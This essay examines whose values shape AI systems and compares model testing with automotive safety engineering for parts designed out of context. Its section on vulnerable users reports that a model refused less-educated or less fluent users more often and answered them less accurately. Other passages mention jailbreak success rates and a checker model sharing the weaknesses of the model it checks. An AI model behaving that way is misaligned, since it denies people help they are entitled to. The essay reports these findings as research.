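The best-known version of the argument is in Haraway's *Situated Knowledges* (1988), which uses the phrase "god trick" for the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere. Haraway argued that all seeing is done with a particular eye. She learned this partly by walking her dogs and wondering how the world looks to an animal with few cells for colour vision and a large part of its brain devoted to smell. The same applies to instruments. A space probe near Jupiter detects only certain signals, which people turn into colour photographs that look like a plain record of what is there.

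Her claim that all knowledge is situated means that every account of the world comes from someone with a particular body, training, equipment and place in society, who could notice some things and was likely to miss others. This doesn't make the account false. Johnson gives the example of two map projections that are both accurate by the accepted rules for drawing a sphere on a flat page. The Mercator projection preserves angles but stretches areas towards the poles, so Greenland looks about as big as Africa, which is actually about fourteen times larger. Readers can allow for this if they know which projection the map uses, but not if they think it has no projection.

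Haraway had been attracted to a more radical view, that every claim to knowledge is a move in a contest for power. It seemed useful against hostile science. But if this view is right, feminists can't offer a better account of the world either, and she wanted one. She also wanted to keep biology's account of the body, even though people had often used it against women.

Haraway therefore rejects relativism, the view that every perspective is as good as any other. Relativists never have to say where they are looking from or answer for a mistake, and she calls relativism the "mirror twin" of the claim to see everything. In her view, people become more objective by saying where they are looking from, letting others challenge them, and combining their partial views.

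Haraway draws on standpoint theory, which Nancy Hartsock, Sandra Harding and other feminists developed from Marxist ideas. Its central claim is that people with less power can be better placed to understand how a society works. For example, a hospital cleaner may know that the night staff prop open a fire door, while the safety manager who wrote the rule about fire doors does not. Haraway thinks we have good reason to trust the view from below, because people subject to power have had practice noticing what the powerful leave out. But she warns against romanticising it, because seeing from below takes skill, the views of oppressed people need criticism like anyone else's, and nobody gains knowledge merely by being a woman or a colonised person.

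This argument is mainly about knowledge, and applying it to values takes another step. For example, a person's social position can affect whether they notice that a rule requiring proof of address shuts out people who live in hostels, and also how much they mind. More evidence can correct differences in what people notice, but it may not change how much they mind, because two people can agree about everything a rule will do and still disagree about whether the result is acceptable.

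### One kind of knower

In *Artificial Knowing*, Adam (1998) applied feminist theories of knowledge to AI. Philosophers often analyse knowledge with the formula "S knows that p", where S can be anybody. In her chapter *The Knowing Subject in AI*, she asked who S was in two large AI projects.

The first was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat founded in 1984 to give a computer common sense by having people enter an enormous number of facts. *Artificial Knowing Otherwise* (Keyes and Creel, 2022) describes one entry, which stated that a driver in mid- or late-twentieth-century America is unlikely to get a speeding ticket for going less than five miles an hour over the limit. Cyc's builders tagged this as knowledge rather than belief, meaning that they considered it uncontroversial. Adam objected that the driver's age, race and gender, and the type of car, may also affect the chance of a ticket. She thought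 the entry described the world as middle-class professional men experienced it.

The second project was Soar, a problem-solving program founded by Allen Newell. Its strategies came from careful studies of how young male students at the Carnegie Institute of Technology solved problems in rather unnatural tasks. The developers treated the students' demographics as irrelevant to whether the resulting theory applied to everyone.

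The two examples have different weaknesses. Anyone with good records, including Cyc's builders, could check whether police stop some drivers more readily than others. Adam identifies an error that the builders were badly placed to notice, but a better-informed entry would fix it. They were also more candid than the label "knowledge" suggests, since they acknowledged that the whole collection represented "TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe". Soar's narrow sample shows only that nobody had found out whether older people or women solve problems differently.

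Adam also proposed systems of her own, including a legal adviser for people who had suffered an injury. Existing programs of this kind usually predicted whether a case would succeed. Hers would show users similar past cases and leave the decision to them, partly because the legal system often undermined women's confidence in their own judgement. Users would then contribute knowledge as well as receive it.

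Engineers no longer enter most of a system's knowledge by hand. Keyes and Creel argue that it now matters even more whose knowledge it is, because machine learning depends on large free collections such as Wikipedia, Flickr's photographs and copies of web pages, each of which includes some people far more than others. They warn that trying to fix this by collecting data from the people left out can make things worse for those people. When critics showed that facial recognition worked badly for some groups, companies used the criticism to justify gathering more diverse faces for their surveillance systems, though people in those groups may be better off if such systems can't recognise them.

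Keyes and Creel suggest federated learning as a partial solution. Each group trains the model on its own machines and sends back changes to the model without handing over its data. This addresses who holds the data but not what the model is for, and they accept that the technique would need social changes alongside it.

### Whose terms define safety

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson raised a similar question about the whole field of AI safety. Major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the largest models. Lazar and Nelson thought the technical agenda guiding this spending was inadequate, and that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies the technology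 together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI.

What counts as a safety problem determines who gets help. If safety means preventing a future system from escaping human control, it doesn't cover a faulty screening program that turns down a tenant for a flat. That may count as a fairness problem, which a different team handles with a different budget.

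Some people think that widening the term "AI safety" also does harm. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes the investor and writer Mike Solana, who called it absurd to put the survival of civilisation under the same heading as whether an image generator draws enough Muslim women as car mechanics. He is right that the stakes differ enormously and that a single term can hide the difference. But the tenant's case is harder to dismiss than bias in pictures. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) suggests keeping both concerns by judging every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, whichever field it comes from. People would still disagree about the merits, but they would have to compare the number of people at risk, the severity of the harm and the chance of preventing it, instead of settling the matter by definition.

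### How judgement enters harmlessness

Developers often aim to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to hide money from her husband. She may be preparing to leave a violent man, or she may be hiding assets before a divorce. The model could explain how to open an account in her own name, refuse, or ask why she wants to know. Which of these responses is harmless depends on decisions that different people make at different times.

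A developer must first decide which principles to write down. It might include one against helping people deceive their families and another in favour of helping people in danger, and these can conflict. In an early method that Anthropic described for Claude, the model drew one principle from a written list each time it judged or revised an answer. If the list has three principles about caution and one about independence, and each is equally likely to be drawn, the model will draw a principle about caution three times out of four on average, even if nobody decided that caution was three times as important.

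*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) explains why a better list of principles cannot remove the need for judgement. Adding principles covers more cases but produces more conflicts between them. Making each principle more specific reduces the conflicts but leaves more cases uncovered. The paper compares the people who rate a model's answers to judges, who also have to weigh principles against one another. But a legal system builds up precedents slowly and can review and correct them, while a rater just picks an answer, and a model trained on that choice can repeat it in millions of conversations.

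Developers next decide who these raters are. When Anthropic collected one widely used set of ratings, it largely let the raters use their own intuitions about what "harmful" meant, which let their personal beliefs shape the ratings. OpenAI selected raters for an early model partly by how well they agreed with its own researchers, which made the raters more likely to share the beliefs of the company's staff.

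Buyl and colleagues measured how much room for judgment this leaves. They used Anthropic's harmlessness ratings and a similar set from Peking University (PKU). Each item contains two answers to the same request and records which one a person preferred. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged which answer better followed each of 21 principles, taken one at a time. In about 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers. In the rest, either no principle favoured one answer over the other, or all those that did favoured the same one.

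Human judgement should matter least when the principles agree. Buyl and colleagues call a choice against such a consensus arbitrary, and they counted how often people, several language models and reward models made one. Reward models are programs trained on human ratings to score answers in the raters' place. Someone choosing by coin toss would go against the consensus 50% of the time.

| Who or what chose | Anthropic's data | PKU's data |
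|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Reward model built on Llama-3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3 8B, after training on ratings | 67.3% | 50.3% |

GPT-4o's figures mean little because GPT-4o also judged the principles, so they mostly measure its agreement with itself. Its role as judge also casts some doubt on the other raters' figures. A rater who went against the "consensus" may have interpreted a principle better than GPT-4o did, or cared about something that wasn't among the 21 principles. Neither data set came with a full list of principles, so Buyl and colleagues borrowed one from another project, and the raters had never agreed to follow it. Calling the raters' choices "arbitrary" is therefore harsh.

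The reward model went against the consensus in about a fifth of cases in Anthropic's data. This figure is more informative because training on thousands of ratings should have averaged out most of the raters' careless departures from the principles. The raters may therefore have shared some priorities that the list of principles left out, although an inaccurate reward model or a mistaken judge could produce the same result.

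Buyl and colleagues measure which principles a rater favours when principles conflict. If one answer is more cautious and the other more helpful in 100 pairs, and the rater picks the cautious answer in 70, caution scores 0.7 against helpfulness. They use many such comparisons to rank the principles, much as chess ratings are calculated from games, and then compare the rankings of people and models. They found that reward models could learn the raters' priorities closely, but that training a language model with a reward model did not reliably give it those priorities. Off-the-shelf models also ranked the principles quite differently from the human raters. So a company could choose its raters carefully and still get a model with different priorities from theirs.

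Combining the ratings involves another choice, and it is easy to miss because it looks like pure mathematics. A reward model gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula sets the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 0 at

P = σ(r₁ − r₀)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of raters want the chatbot to refuse the woman's request and 40% want it to help. The scores then differ by ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41. Developers next train the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from how it behaved before, and a number λ sets how strongly they hold it back. If the model was equally likely to give either answer at the start, the ideal result of this training is a model whose odds of refusing are (60/40)^(1/λ).

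With λ = 1, the odds of refusal are 1.5 to 1, and the model refuses 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred refusal. With λ = 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, and it refuses 98% of the time. The view held by two raters in five has almost disappeared from the model's behavior. If those raters were mostly people who had known someone in a violent marriage, training has discarded the opinion of the raters who knew most about the question. An engineer who chose λ to keep the model's writing fluent may not have known that it would also affect how much the minority's view counted.

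After a model is trained, whoever builds a product with it sets the defaults. A bank might instruct the model to discuss only the bank's own accounts, and a women's refuge might instruct it to assume that callers could be in danger. A woman who contacted both would get different answers from the same model, and both organisations could truthfully call their product harmless.

Finally, the answer depends on how the user asks. A confident writer might explain that she is afraid of her husband and has spoken to a lawyer. Someone less fluent, or less used to explaining herself to officials, might type only the question. Johnson points out that what people ask a model depends on how they see the world. The model can also change the values in what a user gives it. When Johnson gave GPT-3, an early model, texts in several languages that expressed particular values, its output sometimes altered or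 even reversed those values.

### Whose opinions, and whose English

Someone's social position could affect a model at these steps. Buyl and colleagues did not compare raters from different groups, so their percentages can't show that it did, but other research comes closer to showing this.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls and compared their answers with those of different groups of Americans. The overall gap between the models and the public was about as wide as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Models trained only to predict text tended to be closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Models further trained on human feedback had shifted towards the views of liberal, well-educated and well-paid people. The models poorly reflected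 the opinions of some groups, including older people and widows, and telling a model to answer as a member of a group only partly helped.

The critics would predict the change after feedback training, since raters and company guidelines have the most influence at that stage. But the comparison can't show whether the change came from the raters' own opinions, the instructions they received, or the examples the company chose. Raters who weren't wealthy liberals themselves could have produced the same change by trying to please people who were.

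Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of raters more directly in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They recruited people in dozens of countries, asked about their backgrounds and values, and had them talk to several models and rate the replies. Preferences varied with who was rating, so companies that recruited raters in different countries could end up choosing different models. Some of the variation came from the conversations, though, because participants chose their own topics and a model can do well on cooking but badly on abortion. Isolating the effect of the rater requires people from different groups to judge the same answers.

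A user's background can also affect a model's judgments. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models pairs of texts with much the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English, without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, and in imaginary trials were more likely to convict them and sentence them to death. When asked directly about African Americans, the models tended to be much more favourable. Training on human feedback had improved what they said about race openly without removing their prejudice about dialect.

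In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2024) gave models the same factual questions along with a short description of the user, varying the person's education, command of English and country of origin. Accuracy tended to fall when the described user had less education or weaker English, and one model also refused such users more often. The descriptions allow a clean comparison, but real people seldom introduce themselves to a chatbot that way, and a model might react less to hints in someone's writing than to a plain statement.

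All these experiments, and the measurements by Buyl and colleagues, used models from 2024 or earlier. They show that such effects have occurred in widely used systems, and testers can apply the same methods to newer ones. Finding the size of the effect in a current model requires new measurements.

The two kinds of finding also support different conclusions. If a model's views on abortion resemble those of Californian graduates more than those of Polish farmers, people can reasonably disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. But hardly anyone would defend a model that gives a user a worse answer about chemistry because she left school at fifteen. That model fails by its developers' standards as well as hers, though the developers' social position may explain why they overlooked the fault.

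### Principles chosen by a fair process

If no standpoint is neutral, one response is to ask how people with different standpoints could agree. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argued that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection even though their moral beliefs differ, and that this doesn't require identifying the true morality first. He considered three ways of finding such principles. The first is to look for values that different traditions already support for their own reasons, as many do with human rights. The second is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. The third is to combine people's actual opinions by voting or a similar method.

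Behind the veil of ignorance, someone considering the case of the woman who wants to hide money might turn out to be the frightened wife, the deceived husband or a child of the marriage, and so has reason to want a rule that protects all three. That person might accept that the chatbot should explain how to open a private account and where to find help, but not how to conceal property from a court. Few people on either side of the 60–40 split would get everything they wanted, but each could be given a reason for the rule that doesn't depend on sharing the developer's background.

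In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) developed this into a general account of alignment, in which the right target is whatever principles emerge from fair processes. They object that "helpful, honest and harmless" doesn't specify whom to help or whose harm counts, so it gives too little guidance when a system works in many fields and affects several parties. They also object that it has the wrong kind of justification. A developer may have excellent reasons for wanting a harmless model, but people need a justification of the system that is addressed to them.

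This position shares much with Haraway's and with Lazar and Nelson's, since it rules out a company choosing the alignment target by its own moral judgment alone. Unlike the bolder critics' positions, it includes the claim that some principles can be justified across social divisions.

One objection is that someone also has to design the fair process. The 21 principles that Buyl and colleagues used came from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that set out to get principles from the public. But these were its seed principles, the statements that started the discussion, and whoever picks the opening statements influences what people discuss. A hypothetical process has a similar weakness, because whoever imagines the choice behind the veil of ignorance also imagines what the choosers care about.

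Some processes are still better than others. People with a particular social position wrote the rules about who can serve on a jury. When reformers showed that the rules kept women off juries, legislators could change them without first finding someone who had no social position. A process that outsiders can inspect and correct is better than one they can't, which is close to what Haraway meant by objectivity. But an AI company may have no obligation to let anyone inspect or correct its processes.

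### Does abstraction serve privilege?

Gabriel and Keeling's approach depends on people being able to step back from their own circumstances. Some critics distrust that ability. The philosopher Peter Wolfendale (2021) sets out their criticism in *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction* before arguing against the wider outlook it belongs to. As he describes it, the people who could spend their lives on theoretical thought were those for whom somebody else cooked, cleaned and raised the children. Women, slaves and colonised peoples did this work, and thinkers then identified them with their bodies and valued them less for it. On this view, the idea of a mind independent of any body is an illusion held by people who never had to notice the work that sustained their own bodies.

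Wolfendale defends abstraction by distinguishing what enables a way of thinking from what constrains it. People may first learn to count on their fingers, but that doesn't restrict arithmetic to numbers below eleven or to creatures with fingers. His favourite example is a theorem by Stephen Smale, which implies that a sphere can be turned inside out without creasing if its surface may pass through itself. No physical ball can do this, and at the time nobody could picture the process. Several mathematicians, including Bernard Morin, who was blind, eventually worked out a way together. Although their bodies gave them different ways of approaching the problem, they were all thinking about the same sphere.

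He uses this distinction mainly to argue against the idea that minds need bodies, and he answers the charge of privilege only indirectly, but the distinction can be extended to that charge. Leisure may have enabled some philosophers to think about justice without limiting who can use their conclusions. A principle that ignores who someone is can also protect people without power, since a rule against torture that makes no exceptions protects even unpopular prisoners.

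The comparison with mathematics is weaker for values. Morin and his colleagues could check one another's work because a proof is either valid or not. People who disagree about whether a chatbot should help a wife deceive her husband can expose factual mistakes and inconsistencies, but they have no similar procedure for settling any disagreement that remains. Another difference is that Smale's theorem leaves out friction on purpose, while someone who writes "never help users hide money from their families" may have left out violent marriages only because it didn't occur to him that they mattered. Nobody could tell from the wording alone whether the omission was deliberate.

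### Origin and justification

The case that values in AI reflect social position combines the claim that every value in an AI system comes from particular people and circumstances with the claim that such a value can't be justified to people elsewhere. The first claim is true almost by definition, and most of the evidence supports it. The second needs a separate argument, because where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is right.

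The American Declaration of Independence states that all men are created equal, though its main author, Thomas Jefferson, owned slaves. In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, told an audience in New York State that the nation's celebration of its freedom was a sham to the slave. In the same speech he called the Declaration's principles "saving principles". He knew whose position the document reflected, but he objected that the Americans who inherited it did not apply it to everyone. He could object on those grounds only because the principle held for people Jefferson had not had in mind.

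A value's origin can still be a reason for suspicion. Suppose a company's staff wrote a rule about marriage, and all of them came from places where divorce is easy and cheap. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the rule is good than if they had come from many places, because they would probably have agreed whether or not it worked elsewhere. The remedy is to show the rule and the reasons for it to people who live under other laws and see whether the reasons hold up. Some won't, because they rely on local conditions. For example, the advice to open a private account assumes that a married woman may have one and that her bank won't tell her husband.

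That test gives different results for different values. A speaker of any dialect can recognise the reasons against judging people by their dialect, and those reasons don't depend on local customs, so a developer can defend this value as a standard for every copy of a model. But the reasons for a particular answer about money and marriage depend on the law, the courts and what happens to women who leave a marriage. The people who use the system and those it affects have information about this that the developer lacks, and a rule made without them will probably suit the kind of household the developer already knows.

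## The case for separation as a working simplification

If a rule about dialect can hold in every setting but advice about money in a marriage cannot, whether we can leave the setting out may depend on the purpose. On this middle position, separating capability and alignment from the setting is a simplification that is neither true nor false in general, and people should judge each use of it by how much error it causes. A tax office that only wants to pick the better of two models can tolerate more error than one that wants to promise callers a certain accuracy.

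O'Keefe's view that some safety measures belong in the model and others around it fits this position well. The position is about learning, testing and predicting. It has little to offer on whether a mind without a body is possible, because that question has no approximate answer.

### Rooms and cubicles

Herbert Simon, who helped devise the physical symbol system hypothesis, supplied the theory behind this position in *The architecture of complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the ties between its parts are much weaker than the ties within them. Companies are often like this because people deal mostly with colleagues in their own department. Over short periods, each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others. Over long periods, the other parts do affect it, but only through their overall condition.

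Simon's illustration is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms leak a little heat, and the partitions between cubicles within a room leak a lot. As an invented example, rooms A and B have two cubicles each, and each cubicle in A shares a wall with one in B. For every degree of difference between them, two cubicles in the same room each move toward the other's temperature at 1 degree an hour, and two cubicles on opposite sides of the wall do so at 0.01 degrees an hour. After t hours, the gap between the rooms' average temperatures has shrunk to e^(−0.02t) of its original size, and the gaps within each room to roughly e^(−2t) of theirs.

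| Time | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 28.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 14.0 |
| 3 hours | 23.8 | 23.8 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 3 days | 20.9 | 20.9 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| 1 week | 20.1 | 20.1 | 19.9 | 19.9 |

If we assume that the wall is perfect, we predict that room A settles at 24 degrees and room B at 16. That prediction is wrong by only 0.2 degrees after three hours, but by about 3 degrees after three days and nearly 4 after a week. The error grows because the small flows through the wall add up, even though the wall itself hasn't changed.

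A milder simplification still works. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict all later temperatures, because the cubicles within each room have become equally warm. Predicting one room's temperature still requires knowing the other room's temperature, but not the temperature of each cubicle in it.

The tax office could use versions of both simplifications for its helpline. In the first week, it might safely treat the model and its callers as separate. Over a year, callers may learn which wording gets the answer they want, and the staff who check doubtful answers may grow careless. Even then, the office may not need to know about each caller. If the model scores 80 when callers give all the facts and 40 when they leave some out, and a quarter of callers leave some out, it will average 70. If that share rises to half, it will average 60. As long as the two scores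 stay the same, the office can predict the average from the share of callers who leave facts out.

Separation also saves work. Simon imagined a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time and needs about five hundred. Similarly, a developer with ten models, ten scaffolds and ten deployment contexts would have to test 1,000 combinations. If the effects of the three factors add up, 28 tests are enough, one for a starting combination and nine more for each factor.

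Assuming that a system is separable makes it easier to study, but people may make that assumption only because they have no other practical way to study it. Simon acknowledged that nearly decomposable systems are very rare among all the systems one could imagine. He thought they were common in nature, partly because complicated things evolve more easily from stable parts, but he allowed that other kinds of systems might escape our understanding.

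### Where to divide the system

The philosopher John Haugeland used Simon's criterion to argue against separating mind and body. *Haugeland on Systems* reports that he thought the parts of a system meet at interfaces, which he defined as points of contact where the interactions are well-defined, reliable and relatively simple. A plug and socket would be an example. In *Having Thought* (1998), he argued that the nerves between brain and body don't form an interface, because they carry a great deal of traffic with no simple structure. By Simon's test, then, mind and body are one closely knit unit. Haugeland even counted the road from Berkeley to San Jose as part of the system that finds the way there, since a driver only has to choose the right road, stay on it and get off at the end.

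Miłkowski (2017) argues that Simon had appreciated the role of the environment all along. He thinks it is natural, from Simon's perspective, to take the body into account, but that doing so matters much less than supporters of embodied cognition suggest. Simon and Haugeland may be closer than they seem, because where to divide a system depends on what one wants to explain. Separating the brain from the body makes it hard to explain how a person catches a ball, but perhaps not how she adds up her expenses.

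The amount of traffic between a system and its setting is a poor guide to how strongly the two are tied. A chatbot seems to have a much simpler interface than a brain, because a user types a few hundred characters and the model does billions of calculations to answer. But a single sentence from the user, such as "My husband died in March", may completely change the correct tax advice. The equivalent of the 0.01 in the heat example is how much the answer changes when the setting changes, and people can find that out only by trying different settings.

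### When a simplification is justified

Philosophers of science call a deliberate distortion of this kind an idealisation. Weisberg (2007) observed in *Three Kinds of Idealization* that they disagree about what justifies one. They often require either that the omitted factor have a small effect or that there be a way to add its effect back.

People who leave something out may also mean different things by it. Musgrave's (1981) *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory* distinguished three kinds of assumption that economists had confused, and someone who says "this model gives good tax advice" could be making any of them.

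- A negligibility assumption says that the omitted factor hardly matters. The speaker means that the model's advice is about equally good wherever anyone uses it.
- A domain assumption says where the theory applies. The speaker means that the advice is good when callers supply all the facts.
- A heuristic assumption simplifies the early steps of an argument. The speaker is ignoring callers for now and intends to bring them in later.

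A bad week on the helpline would refute the first claim, but not the second if the callers had left out facts. It would show only that the third speaker has more work to do. In *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, Mäki similarly recommends restating an apparently false assumption as the possibly true claim its user intends. For AI, that means asking a developer which of the three claims a test score is supposed to support.

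In 1913 Niels Bohr described the hydrogen atom as an electron that orbits a fixed nucleus and obeys Newton's laws, although he knew this was not strictly accurate. Arnold Sommerfeld later added the effects of relativity, which Bohr had left out. They changed the predicted energies by less than 0.01 per cent and explained a fine splitting of hydrogen's spectral lines that Bohr's model did not predict. At low speeds, Sommerfeld's model gives the same results as Bohr's. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, take this as partial justification for Bohr's model, since its main results did not depend on ignoring relativity.

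Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, object that scientists seldom work this way. They argue that scientists usually start with something simple and have never had the full description, whereas philosophers imagine them starting from the full complexity of the world and removing details that they could put back whenever they liked. Luo and Chua concede this, but argue that checking a simple model doesn't require a full description. Sommerfeld's model of the atom still treated the proton as having no internal structure, but it was a useful test of Bohr's. Comparing a simple model with a somewhat more realistic one can show the range of conditions in which the simple one works.

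This weaker requirement suits AI testing, because nobody will ever have a complete description of a helpline. The office can compare the exam with a trial in which actors phone in and forget things, then compare the trial with a month of real calls. In case 1 of the two-model example, the office could then account for the setting by subtracting ten points from any model's exam score. In case 2, it would have to try each model on the helpline because of the interaction effect.

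### A car part without a car

Car makers face this problem whenever they buy a part that the supplier designed without knowing which car it would go into. ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*), the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". Part 10, which explains the standard and adds no requirements of its own, gives guidance on these parts.

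The supplier of an "out of context" part imagines a context and writes it down, so the term is slightly misleading. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical and electronic manufacturers' association, describes the procedure. The supplier guesses what safety requirements the part will have to meet and what conditions it will work in, then designs and tests it accordingly. The guessed conditions, called assumptions of use, go into a safety manual that accompanies the part. The integrator, the company that builds the part into a larger system, must check that the assumed requirements match the real ones and that every assumption of use holds. If not, the part is unsuitable or the integrator must add safety measures.

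One of ZVEI's examples, software that locks a car's steering column, shows why the supplier has to guess. The lock must engage only when the car is stationary. If the software that processes speed reports zero while the car is moving, the driver may lose the steering. If it reports movement while the car is parked, the column stays unlocked, which ZVEI classifies as safe. But if a bus company used the same speed software to keep the doors shut until the bus stops, a false report of movement could trap passengers in a fire. The supplier can say how often each error occurs, but only the integrator knows which error is dangerous.

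In one of its safety manuals, the chip maker Microchip requires an integrator to respond when an assumption fails. The integrator can show that another measure works equally well, or that the issue is irrelevant because, for example, the car doesn't use that part of the chip. Otherwise, the integrator must estimate how much the failure rate will rise. That estimate adds the omitted factor back, and the integrator is the company responsible for making it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip has 100 dangerous failures per billion hours, and that its supplier assumes the car will contain a separate timer that catches 90 of them. A million cars that each run for 400 hours a year would have 4 uncaught failures a year with the timer and 40 without it.

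*Safety Element out of Context* (2012) discusses how hard the system was to apply in practice, with safety work divided among car makers, their suppliers and the chip makers. ZVEI warns that integrators can easily overlook the effort the safety manual requires of them. Still, an engineer who relies on such a part can find out what its safety depends on, while someone who reads a model's benchmark score usually has to guess what the score depends on.

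### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) compare the two ways of working in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Leveson and other safety engineers work downstream, assessing a system in its context of use. AI developers work upstream, assessing a general-purpose model before anyone has chosen a particular use for it. Based on the frameworks that developers had published by 2024, McDermid and colleagues saw these main differences:

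| | Upstream | Downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of human control | Physical harm to people |
| Finding risks | Measure what the model can do and what could follow | Trace how harm could arise in one use |
| Controlling risks | Test, retrain, filter requests, monitor | Add backups, vary the components, build critical parts to a high standard |

They illustrate the downstream view with a humanoid robot. In a care home, it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers will limit its force. In a factory, the people most at risk may be maintenance workers, and the most important safeguard may be a way to disable the robot before they approach it. The robot is the same in both places, so an engineer could not tell from a list of its abilities which safeguard to build.

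People in the two fields also expect very different failure rates. Traditional safety engineers may aim for one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation, whereas attempts to get round a model's safeguards sometimes succeeded in tens of per cent of tests. McDermid and colleagues point out that this gap is hard to interpret because whether a rate is acceptable depends on how the system is used, which upstream frameworks mostly leave out.

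They still see a use for upstream work. They call the analysis of a safety element out of context similar in concept to AI developers' evaluations, and propose that upstream testers report the general ways a model fails. Downstream engineers would then work out what each failure means in a given place. For example, testers may report that a vision model does worse on images unlike its training data. Engineers who want to take a self-driving car from France to Germany would then ask whether any road signs look different, whether signs that look the same have the same meaning, and whether they are the same size, since a car detects a smaller sign later.

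McDermid and colleagues also warn about parts that look separate but share a weakness. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100 requests, and a second model, which checks the answers, misses one dangerous answer in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, a dangerous answer gets through once in 10,000 requests. If both models were trained on the same data and tend to make the same mistakes, the figure could be as high as one in 100. In Simon's terms, the shared data is a strong tie between parts that appear only weakly tied, and testing each model alone would not reveal it.

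### Assumptions of use for a general-purpose model

If a developer supplied a model the way a chip maker supplies a chip, the tax office would receive a list of assumptions along with the test scores. Part of that list might look like this.

| Assumption of use | How the tax office could check it |
|---|---|
| Requests contain the facts needed, or the scaffold asks for them | Sample real calls and count missing facts |
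| The model can read tax records but not change them | Inspect the permissions of its tools |
| A trained person reviews any answer about a penalty | Plant wrong answers and count how many the reviewers catch |
| The model and its standing instructions are the versions that the developer tested | Repeat the tests after every update |

The profile that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose would describe the conditions in which a developer tested a model. This list would also show which of those conditions the office has to maintain.

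Microchip's three options would also apply to models. An office without reviewers could have a program check every figure against the tax tables, show that its helpline never discusses penalties, or estimate how many more mistakes would reach callers. The last is harder for a model than for a chip, because the share of mistakes that reviewers catch can depend on the model. Suppose that 5% of model P's answers are wrong and reviewers catch four in five of those mistakes, so 1% of its answers mislead callers. Model Q is wrong only 3% of the time, but its mistakes are so plausible that reviewers catch one in five, so 2.4% of its answers mislead callers. An office that measured its reviewers' success with P and assumed the same for Q would expect only 0.6% of Q's answers to mislead callers, and would wrongly choose Q.

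A general-purpose model also comes with many abilities that the buyer does not want. ZVEI discusses a small version of this problem, in which a part contains tested functions that a particular car doesn't need. The integrator must make sure that nothing in the car activates them, and a programmer can check that the software never calls them. The helpline's model can also write poetry and draft fraudulent emails, but it has no separate fraud function that the office could disconnect. The office has to rely on the model's training and on its own instructions and filters, all of which can fail.

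### Uses that nobody can list

The main objection to this approach is that a car part has a few foreseeable uses, while a general-purpose model has more than anyone can list. Even a car part can be difficult to analyse. McDermid and colleagues describe a flat electric motor that car makers might install in four different arrangements, such as one per wheel or a single one on the rear axle. Analysing all the possibilities was more complicated than analysing one actual car. For a model, just ten yes-or-no differences between settings produce 1,024 possible settings, and each further difference doubles the number. Users also adapt models and invent uses after the developer has finished testing.

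Engineers anticipated part of this problem before language models became common. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) noted that machine learning is often used for functions that nobody can fully specify, and recommended separate safety requirements for them instead of a ban. It also recommended limiting machine learning to individual components, rather than using a single system from sensors to steering, because most methods for making a whole system safe depend on its having distinct parts. In effect, the car is built to be nearly decomposable. A company that gives one model control of a whole task gives up the safety advantage of distinct parts.

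The best reply is that the developer has to list conditions for use rather than every possible use. A ladder maker cannot foresee every job people will do on a ladder, but can print "maximum load 150 kg" on the side. That condition rules out many uses without naming them. Each integrator then checks only its own setting, which it knows far better than the developer does, so nobody has to examine all 1,024 settings.

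This reply works less well for models than for ladders. Ladder makers know that weight matters, but developers may not know which conditions matter for a model, and they can't list an assumption nobody has noticed. McDermid and colleagues therefore want monitoring after release as well as work to reduce uncertainty before it. If the helpline gives worse answers when callers paste in letters from their accountants, the developer can add that to the list and warn other customers. This works only if somebody notices the failure, survives it and reports it, which is reasonable to expect with tax advice but not with biological weapons.

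For the gravest harms, a developer might not need assumptions if it can show that the model could not cause them in any realistic setting. This would be the strongest form of separation, and a legitimate simplification if the evidence were good enough. McDermid and colleagues question how strong such an argument can be when nobody fully understands the model, and the argument gets harder to make as models become more capable.

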